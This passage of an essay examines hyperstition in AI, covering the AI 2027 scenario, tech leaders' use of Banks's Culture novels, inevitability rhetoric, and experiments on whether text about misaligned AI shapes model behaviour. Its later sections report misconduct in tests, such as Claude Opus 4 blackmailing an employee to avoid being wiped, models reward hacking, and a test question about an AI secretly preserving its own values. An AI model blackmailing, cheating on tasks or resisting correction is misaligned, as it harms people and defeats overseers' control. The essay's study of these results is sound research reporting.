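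*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is closer to fiction. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, month by month as its AI systems take over the work of improving AI and a Chinese rival catches up. Readers choose between two endings. In one, the race continues and the AI kills almost everyone, and in the other, the company slows down and people survive.

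*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) describes the scenario and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as part of a story of imminent takeover that serves an ideological purpose. It calls the underlying thesis "a speculative hypothesis amplified by a speculative financial bubble". The paper's doubts about what AI can do quickly became outdated. It may still be right about whose interests the story serves, but that would not show that the story changes what anyone builds.

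Kokotajlo and his colleagues say they were trying to predict events, not recommend them, and they offered prizes for rival scenarios. Their story reached people with power, including the US vice-president, JD Vance, who said in May 2025 that he had read it. In the same interview he worried that China would not join an American pause. This doesn't show that the scenario made him favour racing over caution, because he had told a summit in Paris in February, two months before *AI 2027* came out, that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The charge that the scenario feeds the race therefore rests on assertion so far.

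### The Culture novels and *Machines of Loving Grace*

The favourite utopia of people who run AI companies is the Culture, a civilisation in the novels of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks. Its citizens don't need money or work, and benevolent superintelligent machines called Minds run nearly everything. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) collects examples of tech leaders' admiration for the series. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called it formative and "the best picture of a post-AGI future". Musk named his family office after one of the novels, *Excession*. Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg have also praised Banks, who was a socialist and disliked the very rich.

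Boucher and McAvan think these executives use the novels as a ready-made picture of the future to justify what they are doing, including the disruption before the promised abundance. They do not think the executives are trying to turn the novels into fact. If they are right, the novels fail the test, because without them the executives would be building much the same machines and describing them in other words.

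Musk's brain-implant company, Neuralink, is a better candidate. In 2016 he said that people would need a "neural lace", a term he took from Banks's novels, to keep up with AI. He started the company the same year, and its implant closely resembles the idea in the novels. But surgeons had put an experimental brain implant into a paralysed man in 2004, so the technology did not depend on Banks, and the novels at most led Musk to put more money into it.

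Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, deliberately wrote a utopia in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines powerful AI compressing a century of biological progress into five or ten years, and cites Banks's novel *The Player of Games* to argue that the Culture's values are a winning strategy. He later explained in *The Adolescence of Technology* that he had wanted "to give people something inspiring to fight for", which he thought both AI accelerationists and safety advocates had failed to do.

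Amodei's essay attempts hyperstition much as Alex Williams wanted the left to, by describing an attractive future that people would then work towards. But Anthropic was founded in 2021 and had raised billions of dollars before he published the essay, and nobody has shown that a laboratory started a project, or a government changed a policy, because of it.

### Who gains from inevitability

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI (dated 26 January 2026 in Kahn 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*), Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". A belief can be both, since Merton's depositors were also wrong until they acted. Amodei does not spell out how the belief would fulfil itself. He comes closest when he complains that sensational warnings in 2023 and 2024 caused a backlash,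 which made AI risk a partisan issue and left governments gridlocked. The belief might also fulfil itself if people who expect to die whatever happens stop working on precautions.

Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected that Amodei was using the label "doomerism" to dismiss people who speak plainly and to limit what anyone may propose. The best-known pessimists do not think doom is inevitable. Yudkowsky and Soares made their warning conditional in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they campaign for governments to stop anyone from building it. Amodei describes humanity's passage through this period as "both turbulent and inevitable", and his critics think this belief is the self-fulfilling one.

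James O'Sullivan of University College Cork (not the O'Sullivan who wrote about the CCRU) gives the fullest version of their argument in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. Like the slogans of effective accelerationism, executives' claims that AGI is coming whether people like it or not encourage investment and discourage regulation. He also argues that researchers move to the work that seems to be the future while other approaches to AI lose money and staff, so the future comes to match the prediction. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a 2025 paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp add that policymakers who assume AGI will come treat it as a fixed constraint, when it is an outcome they could promote or avoid.

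LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, note that John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955 partly to attract attention and funding for a summer workshop. They think words such as "reasoning" still attract investors, who hear the everyday meaning, while researchers can fall back on a narrow technical one.

The mechanism is plausible, and Altman's 2015 email to Musk is a good example, because he gave the belief that nobody could stop AI as a reason to build it. But the argument is weaker as a general account of the AI boom because, as O'Sullivan himself observes, experts have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades since the middle of the twentieth century. For most of that time the promise did not come true, and funding collapsed more than once when the machines disappointed. Belief in AGI brought in money in the 1960s too, but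 later the methods worked, and investors could see that they did.

Critics also tend to treat talk of doom and talk of inevitability as the same sales pitch. If doom sold products, the companies with the most to sell should talk about it most. But Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were "more hysterical" than valid, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most AI chips, said in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. Altman, who did warn of extinction, has since asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric".

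### Warnings that defeat themselves

A warning can also prevent what it predicts, as some of O'Sullivan's own evidence suggests. He complains that fear of superintelligence led the United States to order developers of the largest models to submit safety reports, and Britain to set up a taskforce on extreme risks. He regards these measures as distractions from present harms, but they were also attempts at restraint prompted by warnings. President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025.

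Other warnings had no visible effect. In March 2023 thousands of people, including Musk, signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for six months. No leading laboratory paused. Musk incorporated a new AI company that same month.

A lawsuit filed in November 2026 is stronger evidence that warnings can move people towards restraint. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the suit cites company leaders' own statements that the technology could threaten humanity, so those statements have created a legal risk for the companies even if they were only marketing.

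On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. This is a considerable change for Altman, who told Musk in 2015 that nobody could stop the technology. Four days after the proposal, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but objected that companies could easily game the suggested measure of ability.

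The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, also spoke on 30 November. His office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out his warning that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and his plan to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement on human control of AI.

In all three cases people acted on the warnings, but they have not yet stopped or delayed a model, so none of the cases shows a warning preventing what it predicted. Such a success would also be hard to recognise. Programmers spent years repairing computers before the millennium bug, in which the CCRU had placed its hopes, and when little went wrong on 1 January 2000, many people concluded that the danger had never been real. The lawsuit could produce a clearer result, because a court order halting a particular model would show what the companies had been about to build.

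## Whether text about AI changes how models behave, 2023–2026

No experiment can show whether OpenAI would have been founded in 2015 without Yudkowsky's warnings. The other current claim about AI and hyperstition is that text about AI changes how models trained on it behave. This is easier to test because researchers can train similar models on different text and compare them, which comes close to Biggs's test.

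### How a model takes up a character

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. During pretraining, the first stage, it is trained on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the internet, to predict each next token (a word or part of a word). For example, it learns to rate "there" as likely after "Once upon a time". In post-training, companies then train the model on examples of good answers and reward the behaviour they want.

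A chatbot is the same predictor continuing a script. The software gives the model the conversation so far, with the speakers labelled, and the model writes the assistant's next lines. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, therefore proposed thinking of a chatbot as playing a part. Post-training defines the part well for ordinary requests. But a user might tell the model that it runs a spaceship whose crew plans to switch it off. If post-training included nothing similar, the most likely continuation may come from stories about such machines, in many of which the machine fights back.

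*Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) later showed how readily a model takes up a part like this. It analyses two long conversations between Murray Shanahan and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Shanahan opened one by telling the model that nobody would see its answer if it whispered, and asked for a story about its situation. Claude wrote about "Charlie", an AI assistant that longs to speak freely while its makers watch. Later he brought up hyperstition and invited the model to dream itself into existence, and it played along. Claude had clearly learned this character from its training text, but because Shanahan coaxed it repeatedly, the conversations don't show whether it would play the part without encouragement.

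### Turner's essay and the word "hyperstition"

In March 2025 Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested that people who worry about AI might be making it worse by writing about how it could misbehave. His essay, *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, discussed what researchers now call self-fulfilling misalignment, in which a model learns to misbehave from text that describes AIs as misbehaving. AI safety researchers had spent years publishing detailed accounts of how an AI might deceive its makers, and companies were training models on the websites that carried them. Turner wanted researchers to measure the effect and laboratories to act if it was real. According to *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise*, a forum post on the history of the idea, he proposed filtering out harmful text and "upweighting positive data", which means giving the model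 more text about AIs that behave well. He told Transformer, for its article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical".

"Hyperstition" is an informal label for this research. Aaron Silverbook, who organises the production of stories about good AIs, works with a team called Hyperstition. The forum post *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* uses the word for the claim that text depicting misaligned AI makes models misaligned. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan, 2026) uses it for a wider loop, in which people publish ideas they have developed with chatbots and companies train later models on those ideas.

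The word "hyperstition" fits better here than it did when Haider applied it to the chatbot Tay. The sentence "AIs deceive their makers" becomes truer if a model trained on it deceives its makers. Nobody has to believe the sentence for this to happen, whereas the rumour about Merton's bank came true because depositors believed it. Even a novel that every reader knows to be invented could have the same effect, so this mechanism is closer than most to the CCRU's "fictions that make themselves real".

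### Four models trained on different text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The baseline model was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed the roughly 9% of pretraining text that came from documents about AI or sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000. For the other two, they kept the ordinary text and added about 1% of artificial documents, including news stories, research papers and film summaries. In one set, AIs facing high-stakes decisions misbehaved, and in the other they behaved well.

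One per cent came to 5 billion tokens in the main stage of pretraining, about as much text as 38,000 novels of 130,000 tokens each. All of it was about what an AI does when it has a chance to misbehave.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make the successor follow the developers' specification or secretly preserve its own values. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so the researchers could use them to test whether any effect carried over. The table gives the share of misaligned answers before post-training.

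| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good AIs had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the held-out questions. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Training on the equivalent of 38,000 novels about misbehaving AIs raised the misaligned share from 45% to 51% on the matched questions and left it unchanged on the others. Choosing at random would give 50%, so both figures indicate almost no preference. Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the training, so they don't know how much the scores would vary between runs.

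The filtering result is better evidence that ordinary writing about AI makes models more misaligned, since removing that writing lowered the share of misaligned responses by 14 and 18 percentage points. But the filter removed general discussion of AI as well as portrayals of AI villains, so the result doesn't show which kind of text was responsible.

Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the same post-training. With a prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline model still chose the misaligned answer on 34% of the matched questions, against 9% for the model trained on the good documents. The model trained on the bad documents also behaved better than the baseline, so a model does not simply copy the average AI in its training text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make that conduct easier to identify and discourage in post-training.

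### Claude and the blackmail test

Anthropic has reported results from much more capable models. In a test published in 2025, a model working as an email agent in a fictional scenario finds out that a company plans to wipe it and that the employee responsible is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, no Claude model has done so in this test since Claude Haiku 4.5.

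*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of remedy. One was to train a model on documents resembling pretraining text, including material about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and fictional stories about admirable AIs. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

The other remedy used examples of the assistant's own conduct. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 cases in which an AI declined a temptation much like those in the tests. The average rate of misconduct across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for declining, it fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users about their own dilemmas,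 worked equally well.

These experiments show that text about good AIs can improve a model's conduct in situations the text does not describe, but not where the blackmail came from. Yet Anthropic wrote on X that it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Leistner 2026, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*). Futurism's *Blame Game* accused the company of blaming the internet, though it quoted Anthropic's admission that its post-training at the time "wasn't making it better".

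Kutasov and colleagues have some indirect evidence. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This suggests that the character created in post-training restrains the model, and that without that character the model falls back on what it learned earlier, probably in pretraining. But pretraining includes much more than stories about evil machines.

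*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* offers two other explanations for the blackmail. The model may have drawn on stories about human blackmailers, because a plot with both a threat and a guilty secret invites blackmail, or reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards successful behaviour, may have given it a weak drive for power. Training on many good stories could suppress blackmail in either case. One commenter fairly replied that the success of the stories at least makes Anthropic's explanation plausible. A direct test would be to remove text about evil AIs from a capable model's pretraining data and then run the blackmail scenario. Tice and colleagues' filtered model comes closest, but it was too small to work as an agent.

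This critic, not Anthropic, called the explanation "hyperstition". Commenters pointed out that the word does not appear in the company's posts on X or in its research report.

### The case against worrying

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has been accused of encouraging the misalignment it warns about. Its reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, predates the 2026 experiments and argues mainly that post-training matters much more than pretraining. It points out that Claude 4 mostly acted like the helpful assistant Anthropic had trained, not like the Terminator. It also expects companies to use a growing share of their computing power to train models to solve hard problems. The project is more worried about the drive to succeed by any means that models could learn from this training than about anything they might pick up from fiction.

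Its main experimental evidence came from Hu and colleagues at Anthropic, who in 2025 trained Claude on one of two sets of fake documents. One set described Claude as constantly "reward hacking", or cheating to get a good score on a task, and the other said it never did. The model trained on the first set cheated more. The AI Futures Project saw two reasons for reassurance. The researchers had added the documents in a separate stage of training, which made them far more prominent than stray pages in a pretraining corpus. Every kind of post-training that addressed the model's behaviour also sharply reduced the cheating, although a slight increase remained in one condition.

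OpenAI's attempt to extend Tice and colleagues' work supports this view. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) described training a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the same documents, then giving it reasoning training in mathematics and code. On the original two-option questions, the versions trained on good and bad documents still differed in the expected direction, but by less. In more realistic conversations and tasks, the difference mostly disappeared, and on some tests the version trained on bad documents behaved better. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents and acknowledged that 340 million tokens might not have been enough.

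Anthropic's results fit the AI Futures Project's position less well, because the benefit of the constitutional documents survived reinforcement learning. The two companies' findings may be compatible, because Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless conduct, which the documents also encouraged, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to problems that had little to do with the documents.

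*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, September 2026) helps to explain when the earlier text matters. It tested the same hope as Tice and colleagues, in a different experiment, on models of up to 110 billion parameters. The researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fair rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained their largest model on 190 million tokens about AIs that follow the charter, and then on 8,192 examples in which both policies led to the same choice. When the two policies later led to different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

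When the researchers changed 164 of those examples, or 2%, to favour the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, even though it still endorsed the charter in conversation. Those few direct examples had more effect on its choices than documents equal in length to about 1,500 novels.

The documents had more effect where the post-training examples gave no guidance. In another experiment, the examples illustrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. The model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained without the charter documents. The benefit shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with general descriptions. They ran most conditions only once and in a simple invented setting, but the pattern fits an objection that a reader had left under the AI Futures Project's post, that a model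 falls back on characters from pretraining in situations that post-training did not cover.

This also weakens the AI Futures Project's use of Claude 4 as a reassuring example. Claude Opus 4 behaved well in ordinary conversation but still blackmailed people in the test. Anthropic attributes this to its safety training at the time, which consisted almost entirely of conversations and gave the model little guidance on acting as an agent with tools. The AI Futures Project was right that post-training usually prevails over pretraining, but this is not very reassuring if companies cannot anticipate every situation their models will face.

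### Whether people should write less about AI risk

If stories about dangerous AIs can make AIs dangerous, one response is to ask people to stop writing them. A commenter on *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* expected others to use Turner's idea as a "cheap rhetorical cudgel" against people who worry about AI. The critic of Anthropic similarly complains that the theory pressures critics to keep quiet and shifts responsibility from the companies that choose the training data to the people who wrote it.

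The experiments give writers little reason to stop. The AI Futures Project calls its scenario "a drop in the ocean". A novel of 130,000 tokens would make up about one part in 3.8 million of the main pretraining text in Tice and colleagues' experiment. In that experiment, even 38,000 novels' worth of bad examples had no effect on the held-out questions. However, the project also cites an expert it consulted, who suggested that text about a particular named model may matter more than text about AIs in general, because a later model might identify with it.

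Companies can also filter their training data themselves, but this has drawbacks. In a forum discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, one of the researchers said they did not expect to recommend removing discussion of AI. A model that knew nothing about misalignment would be less useful to safety researchers and might give policymakers worse advice about the risks. The critic of Anthropic would remove fiction about psychotic machines but keep the arguments for why an AI with almost any goal might seek power. The critic says a superhuman AI could work out those arguments itself and would probably find them online anyway.

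Adding good examples looks more promising than removing bad ones, and Silverbook's project tries to add them. Tice and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of stories from Silverbook's team in some of their experiments. However, the fall from 45% to 9% came from other documents, which the researchers had generated to match their test questions, so it does not measure the effect of those stories.

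Anthropic has the clearest measurements of how stories affect models. Kutasov and colleagues added about 12,000 stories, roughly 30 million tokens or the length of 230 novels, to their other documents. Many were about ordinary difficult conversations, and they showed an AI setting boundaries, handling self-criticism and staying calm. Misconduct fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test and the other documents. The researchers do not know whether the emphasis on psychological health mattered or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked. OpenAI did not get a similar benefit from Tice and colleagues' documents, which suggests that good behaviour in the plot may not be enough. But the two companies used different models and training, so nobody has yet made a fair comparison of the stories themselves.
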